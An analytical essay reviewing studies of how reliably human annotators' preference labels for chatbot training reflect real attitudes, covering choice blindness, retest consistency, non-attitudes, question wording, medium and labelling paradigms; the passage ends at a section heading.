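In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked why. In some trials the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People pointed out the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. In many of the others, they explained what they liked about a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

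In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with chatbot responses. Fifty people each chose the better response in 20 pairs from data that Bai and colleagues had collected for Anthropic. After each of ten of these choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for an explanation. On four of those ten pages, the response was the one they had rejected. Participants pointed this out in only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never pointed it out.

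One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other one, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Most explanations were less striking than this. Wu sorted them by which response they fitted:

| What the explanation fitted | Swaps | Example |
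|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the participant objected | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
| The rejected response on the page | 42 | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected response contained |
| Neither response in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

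Only the 42 explanations in the third row (21%) clearly defend a choice the participant never made. In 87 cases the participant either objected or gave reasons that fitted the original choice, so they had kept at least part of their first judgment. AI models did most of the sorting, and Wu acknowledges that it would help to have people check some of it.

Swaps were hard to spot in this single-author study. The responses were short texts on topics participants had no special reason to care about, and the page showed only one response, whereas many annotation tools show both. Participants matched the original annotators' choices only 56% of the time, which suggests many of the pairs were close.

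Participants may have forgotten which response they chose, although the new page appeared within about a second. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested this explanation. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed them their ratings again with three of them altered by three points. People noticed 40.5% of the changes. Later, the researchers asked them for their original ratings. People gave the exact number for 42.7% of the changes they had missed and 52.3% of those they had noticed, a difference that could be due to chance. For 84.5% of the altered faces, they came within a point of their original rating.

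Sagana and colleagues point out that people may have rated the faces afresh instead of remembering their first ratings. But a fresh rating that matches the first is a sign of a settled attitude, and people who missed the change often gave matching ratings. Forgetting could still explain some of Wu's results, because remembering a rating is different from remembering which of two texts one picked.

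People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured the pupils of people choosing between photographs, since pupils widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person objected, and people later reported having noticed swaps they had not objected to. How different the two photographs were also strongly affected the results. Some people in Wu's study may also have noticed swaps without saying so, since nine described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end without having objected to any of them. A crowdworker who suspects a misclick, or who barely cares which response wins, has little reason to complain.

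Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people noticed the swaps, because annotation platforms would record the same corrupted data either way. But the swaps came after people had clicked. Ordinary annotation involves no swaps, so the training data records the click the annotator made while looking at both responses.

The study does add to older evidence against the idea that annotators can later report why they chose. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position, and people gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist. If a company collects written reasons along with its labels, those reasons may be plausible but wrong.

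The first click may still have expressed an attitude, since a person can sincerely approve of a response and, a moment later, fail to notice that another has replaced it. People may also still be able to recognise their approval while they have it, as Jackson and Pettit's argument requires. But these results suggest that researchers should not wait too long to ask about it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in these experiments can come to like the rejected option more after a swap, so a later report may describe an attitude that the experiment produced.

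### Asking for the same judgment twice

A more direct test is to show annotators the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people rejudged pairs of responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals, because the scale allowed "about the same". Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, so one would expect their preferences to be firmer than those of annotators judging answers to other people's questions.

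Ignoring ties, a figure of 68% fits two different accounts. People may lean towards one response in every pair and click it 80% of the time, in which case two clicks match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Every label is then weak evidence of a settled attitude. Or people may have firm preferences about 27 of the 75 pairs and choose at random on the other 48, matching by luck on 24 of them. Most labels then have no settled attitude behind them. A third round would not distinguish between the accounts, because both predict the same answer all three times for 52% of pairs. The gap between "much" and "slightly" suggests that people are firmer about some pairs than others, but ten people are too few to be sure.

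The political scientist Philip Converse faced a similar problem in 1964, when he found that people's answers on several political issues were a poor guide to their answers on another occasion. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and have found that offering "I don't know" as an option can change the results substantially.

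Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that many labels used in RLHF have the same defect. They looked for repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same message, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types:

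| Type | What lies behind the answer | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A preference built while answering, from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | A problem with the task, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
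| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure doesn't apply to preference labels in general, because the researchers picked these 44 cases for their inconsistent scores. The table leaves out everyone who gave the same reply much the same score twice. The researchers also sorted the cases by their own judgment. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about such exchanges. But a person might like a stock greeting at first and find it tiresome the third time. PRISM also showed people replies from several models to their opening message, so the same greeting could have looked better or worse depending on the replies beside it.

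Ratings can also vary when comparisons would not. Someone who scores the blunt reply 60 on Monday and 85 on Friday has rated it inconsistently, but may have preferred it to the gentle one on both days. In that case, they would have given the same label both times if asked to compare the two.

### Rewording the request

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Here the question stayed the same, and the researchers compared ratings for three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale, while in 70.8% they differed by no more than 15.

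The most extreme example was a pair of requests about tampering with a nuclear reactor. One asked how to override its boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and the other how to maximise power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored them 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and it isn't obvious that these two are. The first sounds like sabotage, while the second could come from someone who wants more electricity, and people rated the first about 15 points higher on average.

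A pair of requests about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability. The average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, so the large differences must have gone in both directions. Only 5% did so for the third pair, two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. People were more consistent when the answer was clear, as with the "much better" comparisons. But harm ratings are most naturally read as reports of belief. A person who rates equivalent requests differently may have an unsettled belief about what could go wrong rather than an unsettled preference.

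The researchers then tested what would happen if a developer dropped the less consistent annotators. They drew panels of five people and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. This filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

These two figures rely on a measure of consistency that doesn't involve repeat ratings. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Someone who rates every privacy request 90 therefore counts as more consistent than someone who separates harmless privacy requests from dangerous ones, so the filter may have removed some of the more discerning annotators. According to an appendix, verdicts changed for 17 requests when the researchers kept only the more consistent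 half of annotators, but also for 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. Some of the changes may therefore come simply from using different people.

### Whether it is only noise

Reward models already treat clicks as noisy, and more elaborate ones can give each annotator or item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and agree that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning, but they argue that the four types still need different treatment. Developers should discard a non-attitude or give it less weight because it contains nothing to recover, whereas they could improve a constructed preference by asking more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that ordinary noise models can't handle errors that lean in one direction, and cite the 13.2-point gap.

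That gap is weak support because of how they measured consistency, but the general point is sound. Annotators without a view who click at random only pull the two scores closer together, but if those annotators all click the longer reply to finish quickly, the reward model learns a preference for length that none of them has.

Others might attribute the inconsistency to inattention, which better instructions or stricter screening could fix. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording, whereas random carelessness would not. But a person who passes a check can still skim a greeting because there is so little to read. The annotator who gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message probably didn't read it properly that time.

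### Reading a reply and hearing it

A change of medium can also change which reply people favor. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate 100 pairs of replies from PRISM. About half read the replies, and the rest heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Both groups gave the same reply the higher average rating in 53 of the 100 pairs, hardly more than the 50 expected by chance. The groups agreed more often when both saw a large difference in quality.

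The medium seems to explain some of the 47 disagreements, though not necessarily all, since two groups of readers would also have disagreed on some close pairs. In a statistical model, hearing the replies moved preferences in different directions for different prompts. The groups favored different replies for 68% of prompts that made sense only after the preceding message, compared with 35% of the rest. Length raised ratings more among readers than among listeners. When explaining their choices, readers wrote more about "detail" and listeners more about "help" and the "user".

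This could mean that people build a preference from whatever the medium makes noticeable, or that they have settled attitudes about two different things. Someone may always want thorough replies on a page and brief ones through a speaker. The people who read the replies weren't the ones who listened to them, so the study can't show that anyone's own preference changed. In practice, developers shouldn't assume that labels for written replies will suit a voice assistant.

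### Attitudes formed while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked for them, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they had turned down. If people had been consulting a stored ranking, choosing and pricing should have put the gambles in the same order. The political scientist John Zaller similarly thought that people hold a mixture of often conflicting considerations about politics, and that the opinions they give depend on which ones come to mind.

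Dana might be like this. The blunt reply seems better if Dana happens to think of the application deadline, and the gentle one seems better if Dana thinks of how discouraging job hunting can be. Both judgments are sincere, because Dana cares about both things, but Dana hadn't formed either one before being asked.

Dana can still express an attitude that is new and short-lived. People who laugh at a new joke had no attitude towards it a minute earlier, and may not laugh if they hear it again next week, but the laugh sincerely expresses their amusement. Similarly, expressing approval requires the annotator to approve at the time of the click, not beforehand. The self-report "I prefer A" is also true if Dana prefers A when clicking, even if the preference formed seconds earlier and soon fades.

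A click can still report or express a preference that the annotator constructed while comparing the responses. But if the annotator has no attitude, the click is either a false self-report or an insincere expression of approval. An attitude that forms only after the click, because the annotator sees A marked as their choice, does not make the click sincere.

An annotator can honestly report a constructed preference, but the label still creates a problem for the company. The company uses the label to shape replies to other people on other days, so it wants to know what people would choose again, and it can't learn that from a true report of a passing preference. Beliefs about accuracy don't raise this problem, because whether the employer's name is right doesn't depend on when Dana first thinks about it.

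Developers could find out how often this problem occurs by showing annotators some pairs again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, which they estimate would add 5 to 10% to the cost of annotation. Repeats would expose an annotator who answers at random, but not one who always takes "helpful" to mean "thorough", because that annotator's answers would be consistent.

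## Whether the question's wording changes comparisons

Changing the question might reveal what annotators take "helpful" to mean. If Dana chooses response B when asked "Which do you prefer?" and response A when asked "Which is more helpful?", Dana probably thinks the two questions are about different things. If nearly every annotator's choice stays the same whichever question they are asked, developers can worry less about the exact wording.

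Very few researchers have tested this directly. The closest experiment is about driving a delivery vehicle around a grid, not about chatbots.

### Judging routes in a delivery game

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of driving in a simple computer game. Participants first learned the scoring by driving the vehicle themselves. In the researchers' examples, each move subtracts a point, a coin adds a point, and reaching the goal adds 50.

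People can sensibly judge a stretch of driving in more than one way. Suppose the vehicle is 10 moves from the goal, and the only coin is three moves away in the wrong direction. Fetching the coin scores −2, while making three moves towards the goal scores −3. But fetching the coin leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal, so it can finish with at most 35 points, compared with 40 for the other path. People will therefore choose the coin path if they judge by points so far, and the other if they judge by the quality of the driving. Most methods that learn from such comparisons assume that people judge by points so far.

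The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions and kept everything else the same. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The other two were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to make people think about points so far, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to make them think about the quality of the driving.

Asking about immediate outcomes made people's answers follow the points scored so far more closely. The effect was small but statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the wording had no effect. Asking about decision-making changed answers only slightly, and chance could explain the difference. This wording may have made little difference because people who were asked neutral questions in these experiments already tended to judge by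 the quality of the driving. They seem to have taken "prefer" as a request to judge skill rather than to report a taste, perhaps because few people have personal tastes in routes across a grid.

In a follow-up with 10 people per question, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They kept the neutral question and the one about decision-making, and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they hoped would make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. Neither reworded question significantly changed answers as intended. Adding "to start with" instead significantly shifted them towards judging the quality of the decisions. On a simpler measure, the share of answers that each rule predicts correctly, the question about decision-making shifted answers slightly in the opposite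 direction to the one intended.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward functions on the answers and checked how often a vehicle that maximised them drove almost perfectly. In the first experiment, answers to both reworded questions led to near-perfect driving more often than answers to the neutral one, provided that the training method assumed the way of judging that matched the question. In the version with tunnels, the question with "to start with" also helped, while the question about decision-making helped only when there were many answers to learn from. The researchers compared the curves for these results by eye, without a statistical test.

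The two experiments are weak evidence that wording matters. They tested four intended effects of wording on how well each rule fitted the answers, and only one was significant. Even if wording made no difference, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The tests also compared individual answers rather than people. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so with nine people per question, one or two unusual participants could account for a small shift.

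Training had a clearer effect than wording. The researchers taught one group of 10 to judge by points so far and another to judge by the quality of the driving, and each group's judgements moved towards the rule it had learned (p < 0.01). If the same is true when people compare chatbot responses, the long instructions annotators read before they start may matter more than the one-line question above each pair.

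The researchers also changed their own neutral question from "Which shows better behavior?" in an earlier experiment to "Which path do you prefer?" in a later one. The people who answered these two questions without any special help had the same training, so comparing their answers would test "better" against "prefer", though only roughly, because the two groups belonged to separate experiments.

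This is hard to apply to chatbots because people usually compare single responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the different ways of judging a path largely agree when the path has only one step. They could differ again in long conversations. For example, a tutoring chatbot that gives away the answer may have a better immediate outcome than one that makes the student work it out.

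### Best for me and best for the world

OpenAI's CoVal project comes closer to the labels that train chatbots. Its 1,012 participants first marked any responses they found unacceptable, then ranked all four responses to a prompt by their own values and preferences. They then ranked the same four by what *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes as "what they think would be best for the world overall". The second ranking is therefore a judgment of what would be good, not a prediction of what people around the world would choose. Participants completed this process 18,384 times and explained both rankings in writing each time.

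In one conversation, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A sets out the considerations and calls the decision personal. B defends people's freedom to choose, C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and D says people should definitely stop because cows are sentient. Fourteen participants ranked these responses twice, and eight gave the same order both times. The other six participants' rankings are below, with ">" for "better than" and "=" for a tie.

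| By personal preference | By what is best for the world | Pairs of responses that swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| A>B>C>D | A=B>C>D | 0 |
| B>A>C>D | A=B>C>D | 0 |
| B>A>C>D | B=A=C>D | 0 |
| A=B>C=D | A>B>C=D | 0 |
| B>C=D>A | B>C=A>D | 1 |
| C>B>A>D | A>D>B>C | 5 |

Most of these changes were slight. Four of the six people only made or broke ties. Each ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so the 14 participants compared 84 pairs under each question. They changed their answer on 14 of these pairs but reversed the order on only six, and one person made five of those reversals.

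That person had marked D as unacceptable because a model should not tell people what they must do, but then ranked it second-best for the world. They moved C from first place to last because, they wrote, it had nothing to do with giving up meat. They may have had one standard for themselves and another for the world, or they may have been unsure what the second question meant.

Small changes can still matter when a contest is close. By personal preference, seven people put A above B, six put B above A, and one called it a tie. By what is best for the world, eight put A above B, three put B above A, and three called it a tie. A reward model trained only on the answers that weren't ties would score A above B by 0.15 for the first question and 0.98 for the second. But only five people changed their answer about A and B, four of them in A's favor. If each were equally likely to move either way,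 at least four of the five would move in the same direction more than a third of the time.

This is one prompt out of about a thousand, and everyone answered the questions in the same order. Some people may have repeated their first ranking to save effort. One of the 14 gave identical written explanations for both. Others may have assumed that OpenAI wouldn't ask twice unless it expected a different answer, and looked for something to change. OpenAI also didn't repeat either question with the same wording, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their order anyway. The 17% of pairs that changed here is only about half the share that changed in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* when people answered the same question again three days later, but OpenAI's participants had only minutes between their answers.

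A comparison of the two rankings across all 18,384 cases would be much more informative, but nobody appears to have published one. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's rankings by personal preference with an AI model's rankings of the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of individual preferences may leave out wider social effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. The rankings by what is best for the world could show whether people still agree with the Spec when asked to think about such effects.

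"Best for the world" and "your own preference" mean different things, and most people know that what they like may not be good for everyone. Even a large difference between the two rankings therefore would not show that annotators are sensitive to small changes of wording. A subtler comparison is between "better", "prefer" and "more helpful", which developers often treat as interchangeable.

### How much "better" leaves open

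If swapping these words does change people's answers, one likely reason is that the words leave annotators so much to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion". Its example is a user who feels tired and asks a chatbot for help. A good response should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety, but a reply listing every possible illness is alarming, and one saying "You're fine, get some sleep" may be wrong. An annotator who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about reassurance will choose different responses, and their choices won't show why.

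Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also must weigh conflicting principles. But the legal system lets people review and correct judges' decisions as precedents build up, whereas annotators make thousands of small decisions that nobody sees. The researchers examined two sets of safety labels, including one from Anthropic, and concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

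A narrower question would reduce this discretion. An annotator asked which reply to the tired user is more accurate no longer has to weigh accuracy against reassurance. If the company collects separate labels for accuracy and reassurance, its staff must do that weighing instead. Buyl and colleagues analysed existing labels and did not vary the question, so their results can't show how much difference a narrower question would make.

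Written instructions can also remove the difference between two words. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of preference labels, annotators should call a response "better" if it scores one or two points higher for helpfulness or overall quality. Annotators who follow this rule have little reason to treat "better" and "more helpful" differently. A researcher who swapped the two words under these guidelines might find no effect, but could not conclude that the words mean the same to people who haven't read the guidelines.

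### Rating one response or choosing between two

Another way to change the question is to ask about one response at a time. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data in two tasks. In one, they rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and said which they preferred, if either. Each student did both tasks on the same material at different times, and two students judged each pair. The researchers kept the instructions vague so that students could interpret "quality" for themselves.

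To compare the tasks, Dsouza and Kovatchev checked which response each student had rated higher. This matched the student's direct choice 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as an answer. By the same measure, two different students choosing directly matched 59% of the time, so changing the task changed the answer about as often as changing the person did. Most of the mismatches involved a tie, though. Students favored opposite responses in the two tasks only 12% of the time, while two students choosing directly did so 19% of the time. Corrected for chance, students' agreement was 0.50 with themselves and 0.40 with each other.

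Only about a quarter of the items that students disagreed on most in one task were also among the most disputed in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and choices may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing.

That may be true, but the study can't establish it, because nobody did the same task twice. Some students would have changed their answers anyway, since they did the two tasks at different times. A 1-to-5 scale also hides small differences. A student who thinks A is slightly better than B may give both a 4 and then choose A when comparing them, without changing their mind.

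Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing between two responses produces more agreement than rating them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that it does for judgments of the visual appeal of images. When five people judged the same 612 pairs, at least four agreed on 65.6% of pairs if they compared the images directly, but on only 52.7% if the researchers worked out the winner from separate ratings. The studies may differ because people find it easier to compare two pictures than two long texts, or because one study used experts and the other used students. Agreement is a poor test of whether the two tasks measure the same thing, because people could agree equally often in both while choosing different winners.

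### A trial of "better", "prefer" and "more helpful"

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which would give annotators the same pairs of chatbot responses and randomly assign each person to answer "Which is better?", "Which do you prefer?" or "Which is more helpful?"

Some studies come close to testing whether wording changes comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues wrote "like" and "prefer" versions of a rating question for a survey of 15 people, but don't report separate results for each version. *LearnLM* (2024), a report on Google's AI tutor, describes asking people who had tried two tutors which one they preferred, which conversation better helped them reach their learning goal, and which was the better experience overall. The designers presumably thought the answers might differ. But people who see all these questions together may try to be consistent,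 or try to give each one a different answer, so we can't tell from their replies how they would have answered one question alone.

Researchers have tested the effect of wording more thoroughly on AI models than on people. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which language models chose between pairs of numbers, names or cities. The question was worded in dozens of ways, including which one the model preferred, liked better or found more desirable. Researchers could easily put the same questions to human annotators.

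A useful trial would need a lot of labels. Suppose 60% of people choose the blunter reply when asked which they prefer, and researchers want to know whether the figure is 65% when they ask which is more helpful. The usual formula for the number of labels needed for each wording is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.60 and 0.65. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The answer is about 1,470 labels per wording. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small shifts are much harder to detect than large ones:

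| Share choosing the blunter reply under the other wording | Labels needed per wording |
|---|---|
| 62% | 9,330 |
| 65% | 1,470 |
| 70% | 350 |
| 75% | 150 |

These figures assume that every label is independent, as it would be if each came from a different person. In practice, someone who likes one blunt reply will probably like the next. If each person gives m labels, researchers need to multiply the total by

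1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' answers to 1 for identical. With 20 labels per person and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The trial then needs about 2,870 labels per wording, from 143 or 144 people.

By the same arithmetic, 450 labels from nine people, 50 each, would be worth only about 130 independent ones. A trial of that size would probably miss any shift of less than about 16 percentage points from 60%. So the weak results from the delivery game don't show that wording has little effect.

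At 50 cents per label, labeling for a trial of two wordings with 20 labels per person would cost less than $3,000, so cost is not much of an obstacle. CoVal was already large enough for such a trial. If OpenAI had given half of CoVal's participants one wording and half the other, it would have collected about 9,200 rankings for each.

The trial should use many pairs of responses, because a result from one pair might reflect something peculiar to that pair. Each annotator should see only one wording. Someone who is asked which response is "better" and then which is "more helpful" will probably assume the change is deliberate and look for a difference they would otherwise have ignored.

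Comparing overall shares could still miss a large effect. Suppose 10 of every 100 people would switch from the blunt reply to the gentle one when the question changes from "prefer" to "more helpful", and another 10 would switch the other way. The blunt reply would get 60% both times, even though a fifth of the annotators answered the two questions differently. To detect this, researchers could ask everyone "Which do you prefer?", then a week later ask half of them the same question again and the other half "Which is more helpful?" If 20% of the first half change their answer and 30% of the second half do, the new wording probably accounts for the extra 10 percentage points.

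### Three reasons for a shift

Suppose the trial finds that 60% of people choose the blunt reply when asked which they prefer, and 65% when asked which is more helpful. This difference could arise for at least three reasons, which call for different responses from the developer.

Rewording the question may change what it is about. Someone who enjoys gentle replies but thinks blunt ones do more to improve a cover letter can truthfully choose the gentle reply when asked which they like and the blunt one when asked which helps more. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also changes the topic, as does asking what is best for the world. Neither set of labels is more accurate than the other, so the developer has to decide whether it wants a chatbot that people like or one that helps them.

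The new question might instead change the speech act people perform, even if they consider the same replies. For example, people might answer "Which do you prefer?" by reporting a preference, but answer "Which reply should the chatbot give?" by making a decision. The ultimatum game experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest that such a change is possible, because people rejected more unfair offers after learning that their answers would train an AI, although the offers were the same.

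However, people can perform a different speech act without changing their answer. If Dana both likes and approves of the blunt reply, Dana will click it whether the click reports a preference or expresses approval. So "better" and "prefer" could produce identical percentages even if expressivists are right that only answers to "prefer" are reports. A difference in the percentages wouldn't prove expressivists right either, since realists would also expect some annotators to prefer the worse reply.

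Researchers could learn more from follow-up questions than from the clicks alone. After Dana has clicked A, a researcher could say that 80% of users chose B and ask whether Dana's answer was mistaken. If Dana was predicting what users would choose, the answer is yes. If Dana was reporting a personal preference, the figure is irrelevant. If Dana was deciding how the chatbot should behave, Dana might reconsider but wouldn't have been mistaken. The researcher would need to ask this after the last comparison, so that it didn't affect how people understood the comparisons.

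The third possibility is that the new wording influences people who have no settled view. The word "helpful" might remind Dana of the application deadline, and "prefer" might remind Dana of how it feels to read criticism. In that case Dana doesn't take the questions to be about different things, and might have given either answer to either question.

Researchers could test for nudges by looking at pairs of replies on which people rarely change their answers when asked the same question again. If the wording "more helpful" changes answers even on those pairs, people are probably responding to a new topic or performing a new speech act. If it changes answers only on pairs where people waver anyway, a nudge is more likely. The test isn't conclusive, because people may waver most when two replies are close in quality, and a real change of topic would also affect those pairs most.

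Another check is to swap words that seem equivalent, such as "prefer" and "like more". If this swap changes answers as much as switching to "more helpful" does, the topic is probably not the reason. But exactly equivalent wordings are hard to find. People can prefer a medicine that they like less, and an applicant may prefer a blunt reply that they like less.

If the shift is a nudge, the developer can't solve the problem by choosing the right word, because neither 60% nor 65% measures an attitude people held before they were asked. The developer would do better to let annotators say they have no preference, and to give less weight to pairs where their answers depend on the wording.

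## Evidence on wording from other labelling tasks and surveys

Nobody has run that trial on chatbot replies, but researchers have run similar ones on tweets, school meals and career choices. These trials were much larger than the delivery game, and several found clear effects. But most changed more than a word, and many had people judge one item at a time, so the results apply only partly to comparisons.

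### Having a feature and breaking a rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people who see a forbidden feature also say the item breaks the rule. They invented a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each code forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they used 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people judged every item in each version of the task.

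One group said which of the three features were present, without seeing the rule. If a person ticked any feature, the researchers counted it as a violation. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. An item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features, so the two methods should give the same result, but the people who judged features found more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

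The number of features could explain part of this. Someone who wrongly ticks each of three absent features 10% of the time will find a violation in 27% of items that break no rule. However, people who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people who had not. They reported features as reasons for a verdict, and someone who has just decided that a dog may stay has little reason to call it large. But in a smaller check, judging the features before the verdict rather than after made no significant difference to people's verdicts.

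Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the benefit of the doubt. Calling a skirt short is at worst a wrong description, whereas calling it a violation could get its wearer into trouble. If so, people were closer to making a ruling than to reporting a belief, and they wanted more evidence first. Another possible explanation is that the rule told people what the features were for. To test this, the researchers told another group the purpose, for example that they wanted to know whether clothes suited an office or school. This group's answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations.

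The researchers also tested a smaller rewording on a subset of the items, but found no significant difference between asking whether an item complied with the rule and asking whether it violated the rule.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, and tested how well they predicted the verdicts of people who had read the rule. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. On average, using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as adding errors to 20 to 40% of the training labels. For forum comments, switching to a larger text model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on people's verdicts instead of feature labels improved it by 5.5%. These models are now very old, but a more capable model would not solve the problem, because it would only predict the wrong kind of judgment more accurately.

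Wording may affect chatbot comparisons less. If a new question makes Dana more reluctant to find fault with either reply to the cover letter, Dana may still think the same reply has more faults. A shift that affects both replies equally doesn't change the comparison, just as adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The finding applies more directly when developers ask annotators whether each reply is accurate, polite and complete, and then calculate a winner, which may not be the reply the same annotators would have called better.

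### Personal views and written criteria

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) urged developers to choose between two kinds of labelling project. In a *descriptive* project, annotators give their own views, as they would in a survey. In a *prescriptive* project, they apply a single view that the developer sets out in guidelines. Descriptive labels are most naturally read as self-reports or expressions of approval, and prescriptive labels are beliefs about what the guidelines imply.

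To show the contrast, the researchers divided 60 crowdworkers in the UK into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets:

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

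The detailed guidelines accounted for nearly all the difference in agreement. Asking about criteria instead of personal feelings hardly changed how often people agreed, and both groups without detailed guidelines tended to disagree about the same tweets. The figures also imply that the more common answer made up about 80% of the labels in each of these groups. If that answer was the same in both, the question didn't much change the overall balance of labels either. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when asked not to.

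This fits the result from the delivery game, where training people had a clearer effect than rewording the question. It suggests that a company could replace "prefer" with "more helpful" above each pair and get much the same labels, while new guidelines could change them a lot. But guidelines may affect labels less for chatbot replies than for hate speech, because listing protected groups is easier than writing down which tone suits a discouraged applicant.

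The researchers warned that developers who don't choose between the two kinds of project end up with labels that neither reflect the range of opinion nor follow a policy consistently. Anthropic's early data may be an example, since its crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) recommends finding out why annotators disagree before making the choice. Developers can then either tighten the definitions and add tie-breaking rules, or allow more than one label per item.

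### The same question on a different screen

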